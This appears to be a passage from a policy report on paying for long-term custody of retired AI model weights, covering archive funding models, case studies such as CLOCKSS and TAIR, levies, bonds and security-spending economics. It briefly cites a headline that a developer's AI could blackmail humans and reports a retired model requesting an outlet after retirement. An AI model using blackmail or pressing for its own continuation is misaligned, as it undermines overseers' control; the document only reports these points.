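Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish three business models for long-term storage, which they call rented, monetized and endowed, and conclude that none has the properties a customer would like. Customers who rent storage risk price rises and missed payments, and may have to pay extra to read their data. In 2012, reading data once from Amazon's main storage service cost about as much as storing it for a month, so an owner might be able to afford to store a collection but not to read it.

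Monetized storage pays for itself when people use the stored data. Gmail, for example, stores messages for free, and Google earns advertising money when users open their mail. People open old messages less often, so the same message earns less every year. Google can respond by reducing the free storage allowance or charging users who never click on advertisements, and the users have no say. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a service has no motive to preserve data that no longer make money, and much the same applies to a retired model.

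An endowment funds an archive in advance but can turn out to be too small. Archives also rely on membership fees, public grants, philanthropy and the budgets of the organisations that house them.

| Funding model | Who pays | When | What happens if payment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | The owner of the data | Every month or year | The storage company may delete the data |
| Monetized | Users or advertisers | Whenever somebody uses the material | The service loses its reason to keep the data |
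| Endowed | The owner or depositor | Once, at the start | No more payments are due, but the fund may run out |
| Membership | Organisations that want the material to survive | Every year | The other members pay more, or the archive shrinks or closes |
| Public grant | A government or research funder | For a fixed term | The archive needs another funder or a new home |
| Philanthropy | Foundations, companies and individual donors | Irregularly | The archive uses up its reserves and then cuts back |
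| Host's own budget | The organisation that houses the archive | In each year's budget | The host closes the archive or hands it over |

A developer that keeps its own old models is using the last of these. In the *BRTF Interim Report*, Lavoie, Eakin and colleagues compare this to dividing a pie of fixed size, since the money has to come out of something else the organisation wanted to do. The alternative is to make the pie bigger by having outsiders who benefit from the archive help pay for it. Each contributor still has to give something up, but less.

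### Why the people who benefit often don't pay

The interim report came from the Blue Ribbon Task Force on Sustainable Digital Preservation and Access, a group of 17 experts from libraries, archives, computing and economics. The US National Science Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and several other bodies supported the task force. Its final report, *Sustainable Economics for a Digital Planet* (February 2010), argued that finding enough money is only part of the problem.

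One difficulty is that hardly anyone wants preservation for its own sake. People want it only so that they can use something later. *A Blue Ribbon for Sustainability?* (2010), a blog post by a member of the task force, highlights the report's advice: "When making the case for preservation, make the case for use." The future use can be very different from the original one. Lavoie and colleagues mention old Royal Navy log books, whose weather records have become data for climate research. They describe some preservation as a hedge, which keeps an option open in case an unexpected need arises. Much of the case for keeping retired models rests on the value of keeping that option open, which is hard to price.

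The Library of Congress' *Demand Side Economics and Digital Preservation* (2011) suggests borrowing methods from cultural economics, such as contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay to keep something. A survey of safety researchers, auditors and historians could do this for retired models. The answers would be rough, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, but the survey would at least show whether anyone outside the developers puts a substantial value on the weights.

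Preservation also has to continue after the original reason for spending money has gone. Lavoie and colleagues give the example of the frigate *Astrea*, which cost £7,855 to build in 1781. By 1798 the navy had spent four times that on repairs. Guarding model weights costs far less relative to making them, but a developer has less reason to maintain a model it has replaced than the navy had to repair a ship it still needed.

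Lavoie and colleagues make a similar point about media companies, which may want to preserve a film only while it can earn money, whereas a library may want to keep it indefinitely. The organisation that holds the material and has the right to copy it therefore doesn't always have the most lasting reason to look after it.

A further obstacle is free-riding, or benefiting from something without contributing to its cost. One person's use of a digital collection doesn't use it up, so each beneficiary can hope that the others will pay. One example is the Protein Data Bank, an international collection of the structures of large biological molecules. According to Lavoie and colleagues, it represented $100 billion of research funding over 37 years, but at the start of 2008 its public archive needed only a little over 70 gigabytes of storage. Many researchers expected free access to collections like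 this and assumed that someone else, such as a funding agency or a company, would maintain them. A small but very valuable archive can therefore have trouble finding money even though its users could easily afford to support it.

Free-riding can close an archive that is worth more than it costs. Suppose forty organisations each value an independent archive of retired models at $300,000 a year, or $12 million in total, and the archive costs $8 million a year. An equal share of the cost would be $200,000. But each organisation could stop paying and still benefit from the research and accountability that the archive makes possible, as long as the others kept paying. If fourteen stopped paying, the remaining twenty-six would each have to pay about $308,000, more than the archive is worth to any of them.

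The developer could limit free-riding by letting only contributors study the models. This would work for the private benefits of access, but less well for the public ones. If a researcher learns from an old model how a dangerous behaviour develops and publishes the result, everyone can benefit, whether or not they contributed.

### The task force's conditions

The final report sets three conditions for keeping an archive going, according to the press release *Blue Ribbon Task Force* (2010), from the University of California, San Diego. People have to recognise the value of the material and select what to keep. Decision-makers need incentives to preserve the material themselves or to do it for others. Everybody involved has to know who is responsible for what. The interim report had also listed a continuing, efficient supply of money and suitable governance, including a plan in case the organisation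 in charge gives up or can no longer do the job.

Anthropic's commitment meets some of these conditions. The company explains why the weights are valuable and which models the commitment covers, and it is clearly responsible for them while it exists. But it doesn't identify a source of money or a successor. *Economics and Digital Preservation* (Berman and Lavoie, 2011), by the task force's two chairs, suggests asking who benefits from an asset, who selects it, who owns it, who preserves it and who pays. An archive has better prospects when these groups are better aligned. At the moment a developer selects, owns, preserves and pays for the weights itself, and gets part of the benefit. If it closed, owning, guarding and paying for them could fall to different organisations, or to none.

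Inside Higher Ed noted that the task force's report did not settle who should be in charge of preservation, how they should choose what to save or who should pay. At a symposium on the report in April 2010, the economist William Bowen proposed including the cost of preservation in the price of access, as the journal archive JSTOR does by charging its members a fee. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, suggested that industry coalitions could preserve commercial material such as television programmes. He thought this would cost little and that the real obstacle was a lack of interest.

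Neither Bowen nor the government's representative encouraged the audience to wait for public money. Bowen accepted that preservation is partly a public good but warned that public funding is unstable. Thomas Kalil, of the White House's science office, said a "preservation czar" was unlikely and that most of the progress would have to come from the people attending.

### Where research repositories get their income

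The largest survey of how digital archives are funded is the OECD's *Business models for sustainable research data repositories*, which examines the income, costs and business models of 48 archives that keep scientific data for other researchers to use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, released the study with CODATA, an international committee on research data, on 11 December 2017, according to the FAO. It warned that rising volumes of data and demands for open access were putting growing financial pressure on repositories.

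A summary by the Digital Repository of Ireland lists five main sources of income: structural funding (long-term support from a public funder), money from a host institution, charges for depositing data, charges for access, and fees for extra services or facilities. The study recommends that repositories review their business models regularly, because funders and users change.

Charging for access conflicts with the aim of making research data open to everyone. Deposit charges avoid this conflict, and they suit a sealed archive especially well because they don't depend on anyone reading the contents. A developer could pay this charge each time it retires a model, but the money would have to go into an endowment so that the archive didn't rely on new deposits for income.

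Income from several sources is safer than income from one, provided the sources don't all fail together. If five AI developers were paying for the same vault, a general collapse in the AI industry could affect all of them at once. A university or a government might do more for the archive's stability than a sixth developer, even if it contributed less.

### Four archives and their income

CLOCKSS is a non-profit archive that academic publishers and research libraries run together. It keeps copies of electronic journals and books at twelve libraries around the world. Publishers pay yearly fees based on their revenue, and libraries pay according to their budgets. Nobody can read the copies unless a publisher closes or stops offering a title and no other publisher takes it over. CLOCKSS can then declare a trigger event and make the material free for everyone, as it has done for dozens of journals.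 Publishers and libraries have kept paying because both benefit. Libraries worry about losing journals that they only rent electronically, and publishers can reassure them by showing that the journals will survive.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library founded in 1996, provides free access to old web pages, books and recordings. It receives donations and grants, and charges libraries for archiving websites and digitising books. Its budget is in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Millions of people use its collection of old web pages, so it has many possible donors and can easily explain what their money does. But it has no guarantee that they will give next year, and the disk shortage of 2025 and 2026 raised its costs without increasing what donors could afford to give.

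TAIR, the Arabidopsis Information Resource, had to replace its government grant with subscriptions. It is a database of genetic information about a small plant that biologists often use in experiments. The US National Science Foundation supported it from 1999 but phased out the grant, which ended in 2013. TAIR's staff set up a non-profit company and started charging universities, companies and other institutions for access. Many paid because their researchers used the database regularly and the staff kept improving it. To preserve some of the openness that the grant had paid for, TAIR allows limited free use and releases its newer data to everyone after a year. The delay gives institutions a reason to subscribe instead of waiting for others to pay.

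The UK's national Arts and Humanities Data Service, set up in the mid-1990s, kept digital material from research in subjects such as history, archaeology and literature. Its money came from the Arts and Humanities Research Council and from JISC, a body that supports technology in British universities. In 2007 the council decided to end its funding, arguing that universities could look after this material themselves, and the national service closed in 2008. Some parts survived with universities as hosts. The University of Oxford kept the Oxford Text Archive, and the Archaeology Data Service still operates at the University of York, where it charges for deposits that some archaeology projects can pay for.

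The main difference between the two archives that lost a major grant was that TAIR had regular users who would notice at once if it disappeared, so it could ask them for money. A vault of retired weights would be more like the British service in this respect, and could not count on building up enough paying users in the year or two between learning that its funding would end and losing it.

These four cases are not a representative sample, and archives that fail without publicity are easy to overlook. *2020 NDSA Agenda for Digital Stewardship* (Altman, Cariani and colleagues, 2020) describes several failures and near-failures among the organisations that coordinate preservation. The Digital Preservation Network, which American universities had set up to keep copies of one another's collections, announced its closure in December 2018 and stopped operating the following February. A few months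 later the Keepers Registry, a list of which archives preserve which journals, announced that its funding was ending, and it nearly disappeared. Membership and cooperation therefore protect an archive only as long as its members find it worth paying for.

Altman and colleagues conclude that archives cannot sustain their continuing work on external grants. CLIR's *Of Mice and Memory* had already described preservation efforts as largely one-off activities funded by grants from public agencies and philanthropic organisations. A grant can pay for building a vault, but it is a poor way to pay guards, whose wages are due every year. Altman and colleagues are more positive about their own alliance, which began at the Library of Congress and later moved to the Digital Library Federation, which supported it generously. A host can withdraw without ending the work if another organisation is ready to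 take over.

### Charging for a sealed archive

An archive of secret weights could earn hardly any of this income. Advertising and ordinary subscriptions require users, and the developer retired the models because it no longer wanted to offer them to users. The archive could charge researchers for supervised visits, but if each study brought in $10,000 after its own costs, an independent vault would need 800 studies a year to raise $8 million. With more than two new studies starting every day, the archive would no longer be dormant, and it would need more staff and probably stronger security.

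Donations would also be harder to attract. The Internet Archive's donors can use what they pay for and see that it is still there. An archive of weights could show donors almost nothing, and the tighter its security, the harder it would be for outsiders to check its work. A few wealthy donors might still give because they care about AI safety, history or the welfare of AI systems, but the archive would then depend on their continued interest and on that of whoever inherits their money.

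Membership looks more promising. Organisations already pay CLOCKSS every year, in effect as insurance, to keep material that they cannot open and hope never to need. AI developers, their large customers and research institutions could insure against the loss of important models in a similar way. CLOCKSS also shows that producers and users can agree in advance when to open a closed collection, and can share control so that no single publisher decides.

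An archive of closed model weights would need to respond differently to a trigger event. CLOCKSS keeps its promise by releasing journals to everybody, and those journals were already available to subscribers. A developer's weights may still be dangerous, or valuable to competitors, when the company closes, and publishing them then could do the harm that the security was meant to prevent. The archive would instead have to transfer custody to another trusted guardian. That guardian would still need money to protect the weights, whereas CLOCKSS can let anyone host a journal once it is free.

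A vault for retired AI models would also have far fewer possible members. CLOCKSS can spread its costs over hundreds of publishers and libraries, so losing one makes little difference to the rest. If five AI developers equally shared a vault that cost $8 million a year, each would pay $1.6 million. If one closed, the other four would each have to pay $2 million, and they would be guarding a former competitor's weights. Large customers that use the models to make important decisions could also join, but almost nothing now requires them to be able to rerun an old model.

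CLOCKSS also depends on keeping many copies, which is risky for secrets. If each site had a 1% chance of theft over ten years, as in the earlier example, twelve sites would have an 11% chance of at least one theft. Developers are also unlikely to let competitors hold readable copies of their weights. They could instead keep the encrypted files in one or two vaults and split the key among the members, so that no single developer controlled the archive, much as no single publisher controls CLOCKSS. A vaulting company could store the tapes without being able to read them.

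This arrangement would do less to prevent free-riding. CLOCKSS gives released journals to everyone, including libraries that never contributed. Portico, a similar archive, normally gives released material only to participating libraries, so a library has more reason to join. Developers could likewise protect only the models of members that keep paying, but if a member left, the weights that the archive was meant to protect would be lost or exposed.

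## Who should pay once a model earns nothing

The developer is the most obvious organisation to pay for keeping a retired model, because it created the liability, took the revenue and could foresee the cost. The money is easiest to collect while customers are still paying to use the model. The developer would put a sum into a separate fund during the model's year or two of service, and the fund would pay for storage and guards afterwards. This arrangement works better for models released from 2026 onwards than for older ones.

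### Whether the developer owes the money

A closed reactor or oil well stays dangerous whatever its owner wants, but a developer can delete a model in minutes and then has nothing left to guard. Creating a model therefore commits the developer to decades of costs only if it ought to keep the model, either because it has promised to or because deletion would wrong somebody. Anthropic has promised, so it has created a liability for itself. If a developer has promised nothing, the case for keeping the model depends on the claims of others, such as a person whose loan application the model helped to reject, or possibly the model itself.

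Bostrom and Shulman think that AI creators must consider the welfare of any AIs they create that have moral status. They count both the original developer and anyone who starts a particular instance as creators, and they place the same obligation on society in general. On that view, customers and taxpayers owe something too. The commentator Janus, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts more of the burden on the developer, because "there is some responsibility that comes with bringing something into the world". Janus was asking for continued access to old models, which costs far more than storing them. Mowshowitz replied that a company's wealth is not a compelling reason for it to spend money, and that advocates have to show what the spending would achieve.

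The claim about revenue is true, but for years the revenue didn't cover the costs. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and its computing costs over that period were far higher, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Investors therefore paid for much of the work on the twelve models Anthropic retired by the end of 2025.

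A developer that loses money still has its obligations, just as an unprofitable mining company still has to clean up its mine, but losses do affect what it can afford. The example developer needed to contribute about $1.95 million per model to pay its archive staff permanently, or $11.7 million a year for six models. Anthropic could now easily afford that amount, which would have been more than a quarter of its revenue in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 0.25% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion and had about 85 cents of every dollar left after the cost of serving customers, compared with 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

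Cloud companies also took a share of the money, so one could argue that they should help pay for the archive. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. But charging the developer is simpler, and the developer can pass some of the cost on through its prices.

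A developer can easily foresee that it will retire a model, because the median model in Ku and Siddiqui's list lasted only about 16 months. It will find it much harder to predict how much protection the model will need in thirty years, or whether anyone will think it should have kept the model. Anthropic first promised to keep its models in November 2025, so it could hardly have budgeted for this when it released the first Claude models in 2023. By October 2026 it was warning investors about related costs. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that its models may have or could develop moral status, and that it might adopt safeguards beyond what the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. A developer releasing a model now would find it difficult to claim that it could not have foreseen the need for long-term care.

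### What 0.1% of running costs would buy

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that it could be "morally reasonable" to spend roughly 0.1% of an AI's running costs on storing it. They don't explain how they chose the figure. It covers only storage, whereas most of the example developer's costs come from guarding.

The next table uses recent accounts to put a dollar figure on the proposal. The figures for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 come from Tom's Hardware, including its estimate of the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The third-quarter figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and the OpenAI figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors. The yearly rates are twice the half-year figures and four times the quarterly one.

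| Spending | Yearly rate | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serving paying customers, first half of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.8 million |
| The same, plus free access | up to $6 billion | up to $6 million |
| Anthropic, all computing, first half of 2026 | $17.9 billion | $18 million |
| Anthropic, all computing, third quarter of 2026 | $20 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, payments to Microsoft, 2025 | nearly $17 billion | nearly $17 million |

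The rows for serving customers and free users are closest to what Bostrom and Shulman mean, because the larger totals include training and research. Six million dollars a year would pay the $2.3 million for guarding sixty models at RAND's level SL3 inside a working company. It would also cover three copies of all the checkpoints, for a total of $5.3 million, but not the $8 million that an independent archive might need.

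A smaller developer would have more trouble, because 0.1% yields $2.3 million a year only if running the models costs $2.3 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's level in the first half of 2025. The percentage is also a little low for building a permanent fund. Contributions of $11.7 million a year would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's running costs of up to $6 billion.

Whether 0.1% of the cost of running the models would cover storage alone depends on what the developer stores. If the example developer saved the final state of every instance, one year of those states would fill about 18,000 petabytes. Storing even a single copy at archive prices would cost about $219 million a year, and 0.1% would cover that only if running the models cost at least $219 billion a year. Three copies of ten years of transcripts would cost about $260,000 a year.

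### Paying out of current revenue

The best objection to a separate fund is that the sums are too small to need one. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times. The $8 million for an independent archive would be about 0.01% of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A company with that much money can pay eight archive staff without a separate fund.

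A fund also ties up money that the developer might use better. The full endowment for an independent archive was $412 million, assuming a 3% return. A company growing as fast as Anthropic might expect to earn much more than 3% by investing in itself, and could reasonably prefer to pay later.

But paying now would be cheap. The $412 million is only 0.5% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November 2026. Current revenue is also a reliable source only while it is plentiful. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, and the company cannot cancel most of them. If growth stalled, it would still owe those payments, and guards for old models would be one of the easier things to cut. A fund held separately would also survive if the developer became insolvent.

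New shareholders may add to the pressure. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) says they will be watching for progress towards a business that doesn't constantly need new capital. Anthropic has some legal protection against demands to cut everything that makes no money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of other affected people and against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Directors could defend keeping an archive on those grounds, but they could probably also defend closing it, since the wording doesn't mention old weights.

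A developer that wants to keep its cash could buy a guarantee from a bank or insurer, which would pay into the fund if the developer failed to. The developer would pay a yearly fee, and the guarantor would want to know how large the eventual bill could be. But the archive's funding would no longer depend on the developer's finances at the time it retired later models.

### Asking the public or the users to pay

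The public would get much of the benefit from research on old models, which is a good argument for some public money. It is a weaker argument for taxpayers to pay for security, because security also protects a private company's trade secrets, and the company could make it unnecessary by publishing or deleting the weights.

It might be fair for the developer to pay for custody and for public funders to pay for research. Keeping one model running for researchers all year would cost about $420,000 on the earlier assumptions, and a science agency could buy a few weeks at a time. The agency could make access a condition of the grant, so that the public could use what its money bought. The developer would still have to pay the guards in years when no agency wanted to fund research.

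Users have already helped to keep one retired model running. On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through a full retirement under the company's new commitments. Anthropic kept it available to all paid subscribers to its chatbot and, on request, to outside developers, and said it intended to grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were attached to the model's character. In a retirement interview, the model asked for somewhere to share its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter of weekly essays for at least three months.

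Subscribers don't pay extra for Opus 3. Their subscriptions fund it along with the newer models, so people who never use Opus 3 help pay for it. Anthropic has not published what this costs or how many people use the model, and it has not committed to doing the same for other models. According to Mowshowitz, keeping any old model available requires engineers to keep it compatible with changing systems, and the company must either leave machines idle between requests or make users wait while the model loads. He could not estimate the total cost even to the nearest factor of ten.

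A surcharge would show whether enough people care about a retired model to pay for it. At $2 a month, about 17,500 users would cover the $420,000 a year for running one model on sixteen processors. About 1,600 would cover the $38,000 a year for guarding its weights, which is one model's share of the $2.3 million budget. A well-loved model could probably attract that many for a while, but one that helped banks assess loans might not, although a court could have a better reason to want it back. Revenue from user fees also falls as people move on, while the guards' wages rise.

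The developer could instead charge users while there are still many of them, by including the cost of retention in the ordinary price. This is hardly different from making the developer set money aside, because it will try to recover that money from its customers anyway.

### Reactors and oil wells

Owners of US nuclear power stations must set money aside to dismantle them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, uses a formula to set the minimum amount. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the formula starts from $105 million in 1986 prices and adjusts for changes in the costs of labour (weighted at 65%), waste burial (22%) and energy (13%). The minimum is now several hundred million dollars. Most owners have built up the money during the reactor's working life, in a trust outside their control. They report the balance every two years, and every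 year once the reactor is within five years of closing. When checking whether the fund is large enough, they can generally assume it will earn at most 2% a year after inflation.

A similar formula for an archive of final weights would depend almost entirely on wages. If wages rise 1% a year faster than inflation, the example developer would need a $204 million fund for archive staff at the cautious 2% return, about twice the $103 million needed at a 3% return.

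Regular checks don't help much if the formula is wrong. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the formula with detailed cost estimates for twelve reactors. For five of them, the formula gave only 57% to 76% of the detailed estimate. The formula also leaves out the cost of storing used fuel, the part of the job most like guarding an archive.

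Customers paid for the permanent disposal of that fuel through a separate charge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which the government began collecting from nuclear power companies in 1983. The money went into a fund that grew to tens of billions of dollars, but the government never opened a permanent disposal site, and it stopped collecting the charge in 2014 after a court ruling. Most of the fuel is still at the power stations. A levy on AI use could also raise money without providing the storage it was meant to fund if nobody had decided who would run the archive.

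Oil and gas companies drilling on federal land give the government a bond, which pays for plugging the wells and restoring the land if they don't. The GAO reported in 2019 that these bonds were worth an average of $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than ten years earlier after adjusting for inflation. Cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 in the cheaper cases and $145,000 in the more expensive ones. Of the bonds that the GAO could match to particular wells, 84% would not have covered even the lower cost.

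Most companies posted only the minimum bond, and the government had not raised the minimums since the 1950s and 1960s. A company could also cover all its wells in a state with one $25,000 bond, so the amount per well fell as the company drilled more. The government raised the minimums sharply in 2024.

An independent archive would need a fund of about $412 million. If the fund fell short by the same proportion as the average well bond at the lower clean-up cost, it would hold about $44 million and run out in the sixth year. A single bond covering any number of models would be less of a mistake than it was for wells, because guarding sixty models costs little more than guarding six. But a fixed sum would lose value as the well bonds did, so a regulator would have to tie it to wages from the start.

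### What the law requires developers to keep

No comparable rule makes AI developers keep their models. Article 18 of the EU's AI Act covers documents, not working models, for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market or into service. According to Ku and Siddiqui, it covers only the technical documentation, the company's quality management records, any documents from outside certifiers, and the declaration that the system meets EU rules.

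Article 18 of the Act requires each member state to decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or stops trading within the ten years. Documents are cheap to keep, so this doesn't require a large fund.

Adding weights to the list would be difficult because the provider of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, often builds it on a model rented from another company and has never had the weights. A duty to keep them would have to apply to the model's developer, which may not know which of its customers' decisions someone will want to review.

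US law has a similar gap. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models makes developers publish safety documents and keep the full versions of any they redact for five years. It doesn't require them to keep the models. A court can order a company to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, but only once there is a dispute, and by then the developer may already have deleted the model.

### When deleting is cheaper

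Because no law requires retention, a badly designed levy could reduce the number of models developers keep. Suppose developers A and B each release six models a year. A keeps its retired models and pays a levy of $1.95 million for each, while B deletes its own and pays nothing. A pays $11.7 million a year, about 1% of the $1.2 billion the example developer would spend on creating six models. B can spend the same amount on training, and researchers lose every model B has retired.

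A also has a reason to delete models. If it already has a guarded archive, keeping one more model adds only about $2,500 to the permanent cost, for storage. The levy charges it $1.95 million, nearly 800 times as much. Suppose one of A's models is worth $1 million to A, for its own research and reputation, and $2 million to outsiders. A would keep the model without the levy, but with it A saves money by deleting the model, and the world loses $3 million of value to avoid $2,500 of storage. The fund also shrinks, while its main expense, the guards, stays the same.

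A levy on each model that a developer keeps is therefore a mistake, even if it raises the right total. Developers should pay whether or not they keep the model. If A and B both had to pay $1.95 million when they trained or released a model, B could no longer avoid the charge by deleting the model. The fund would pay to guard any weights that B kept, so keeping them would cost B almost nothing extra.

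A charge on training would cover models that never reach the public, but a regulator would have trouble measuring how much training a developer does. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. A charge on each release would be easier to administer, but developers would argue about what counts as a separate model, since two products can share one set of weights. The simplest option might be a percentage of spending on all computing other than serving. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a 0.1% charge would raise about $11.9 million a year, equal to about six contributions of $1.95 million. A regulator could exempt models whose weights are already public, since those don't need guarding.

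But B may have other reasons to delete the model. Someone could use it to help prove in court that it gave harmful advice, and deleting the weights prevents their theft. With a charge at training, B saves no money by deleting the model, but these other reasons remain. If the aim is to let outsiders review old decisions, B also needs a duty to keep the model.

A duty without a levy has the opposite weakness. B would have to keep its models but could do so as cheaply as possible, perhaps with one copy and poor security, which would expose valuable weights to a risk of theft that deletion would have prevented. The rule would therefore need a minimum level of protection and a way to check it. B could give the regulator a short fingerprint of the weights at release, and an inspector could later compute it again on B's premises to confirm that B still has the files. That check is fairly easy, but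 checking the guards and locks would take proper audits. The rule would also need to let developers seek permission to delete a model that is too dangerous to keep, but without a refund, so that nobody could make money by exaggerating the danger.

Bostrom and Shulman prefer joint action to having the most ethical developers take on burdens that leave them unable to compete. In 2023 they also thought it was too early to call for government regulation of how companies treat AI systems. A company with Anthropic's revenue could pay $11.7 million a year on its own with little effect on its ability to compete. But that would secure only its own models, so a shared rule would mainly be useful for saving the models of developers like B.

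## When an old model needs less protection

Guarding a retired model would cost less over the decades if the developer could safely reduce its protection as it aged. Newer models soon outperform it, so a thief has less to gain from stealing it. In the worked example below, a developer that considers only its own commercial losses should spend $4 million a year on extra security for a newly retired model, and nothing extra three years later. But a theft could also cause harm that doesn't shrink as the model ages, and much of that harm would fall on other people.

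### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It covers a firm that is deciding how much to add to the security it already has. Suppose a theft would cost the firm *L*, and the probability of a theft in a given year is *p* if it adds nothing. If it spends a further *z*, the probability falls to *P*(*z*). The average net benefit of the spending is

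(*p* − *P*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb split the probability into the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds, and assume that spending reduces only the second. They also assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−*P*′(*z*) × *L* = 1,

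where *P*′(*z*) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises.

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $25 million a year. If spending *z* million dollars on security cuts the chance to 5%/(1 + *z*), then $1 million halves it and $4 million reduces it to 1%. At $4 million, the expected loss falls to $5 million a year and another dollar of spending would save about a dollar, so the developer should stop there.

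This formula belongs to one of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied. For every function in both families, the best amount to spend is less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example, that limit is about $9.2 million. For formulas like the one here, the limit is lower, at 25% of the expected loss.

The next table shows what happens if the loss falls fourfold each year while the chance of theft without extra spending stays at 5%.

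| Years since retirement | Loss from a theft | Expected loss per year | 37% ceiling | Best extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $25 million | $9.2 million | $4 million |
| 1 | $125 million | $6.3 million | $2.3 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 | $31 million | $1.6 million | $575,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | $7.8 million | $391,000 | $144,000 | nothing |

At first the ceiling is above the $8 million a year assumed for an independent vault at RAND's level SL3, but after three years it is below the $250,000 a year assumed for one member of the archive staff. The 5% already assumes some basic protection, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean leaving the model unprotected.

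The table covers one model, but a vault protects many at once, a case that Gordon and Loeb left out. If the theft of a newly retired model would cost the example developer $500 million, the total potential loss for its archive levels off at about $4 billion as new models keep arriving. The six newest models account for three-quarters of that total. Models that retired at least three years earlier account for less than 2%, so on commercial grounds the developer could move them to a cheaper vault.

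### When the 37% limit fails

The limit depends on how spending reduces the risk. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justifies spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to almost 100%. His examples start from threats that enough money can remove completely. Suppose $24 million would eliminate the risk in the example, with each dollar removing an equal share of it. The developer should then spend the whole $24 million to avoid an expected loss of $25 million.

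According to Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, two mathematicians, Baryshnikov and Lelarge, later showed independently that the 37% limit holds if the logarithm of the breach probability is a convex function of spending. Roughly, this means that no dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. Taking an archive offline could break this condition, because disconnecting it partly reduces the risk much less than disconnecting it fully.

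Ebel and Mitra changed another assumption by letting attackers decide how hard to try based on what they could gain. In their model, the best amount for the defender to spend is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. In one example, a breach costs the defender 10 units and earns the attacker 10. The defender does best by spending about 6.9, which is enough to make any attack unprofitable, while Gordon and Loeb's formula gives 1.7.

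Fixed costs are another problem for an archive. Gordon and Loeb assumed there were none, but a developer can't staff a tenth of a guard post. Ten guards costing a total of $1 million a year would raise security spending by only 4% of a $25 million expected loss. By the third year, the expected loss would have fallen to less than half the cost of the guards, so the developer would have to remove the whole post or move the model.

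The original Gordon-Loeb model also covers a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets spending change over time, as security becomes obsolete and attacks tend to come in bursts. One attack makes another more likely soon afterwards, so the defender should spend more after an attack. A fixed timetable for reducing protection would not allow for this. If thieves attacked a developer's archive in the third year, the AI model's age would be a poor reason to go ahead with a planned cut.

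### The falling value of stolen weights

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level has been falling about fourfold a year, because of better algorithms and cheaper computing. Stealing a model saves the thief this cost, so the model becomes less worth stealing as the cost falls. Ord was considering a future in which developers stop making training runs larger and instead let models do more computing for each answer, which would make even the newest weights less worth stealing. The argument applies to a retired model whether or not that happens, because its training has already ended.

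However, the fourfold figure describes the cost for someone who already has the chips, data and staff to train a model. A criminal group with none of these couldn't train a replacement even at a tenth of the price, so stolen weights might stay valuable to it for longer.

Such a group could instead download an open-weight model, which anyone can use for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The median model in Ku and Siddiqui's list stayed on sale for about 16 months. If it was among the best when it came out, a free model of similar general ability would have been available for about a year when it retired.

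The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Estimates for cyber skills are also higher. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer estimate of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, and found it far behind the best American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

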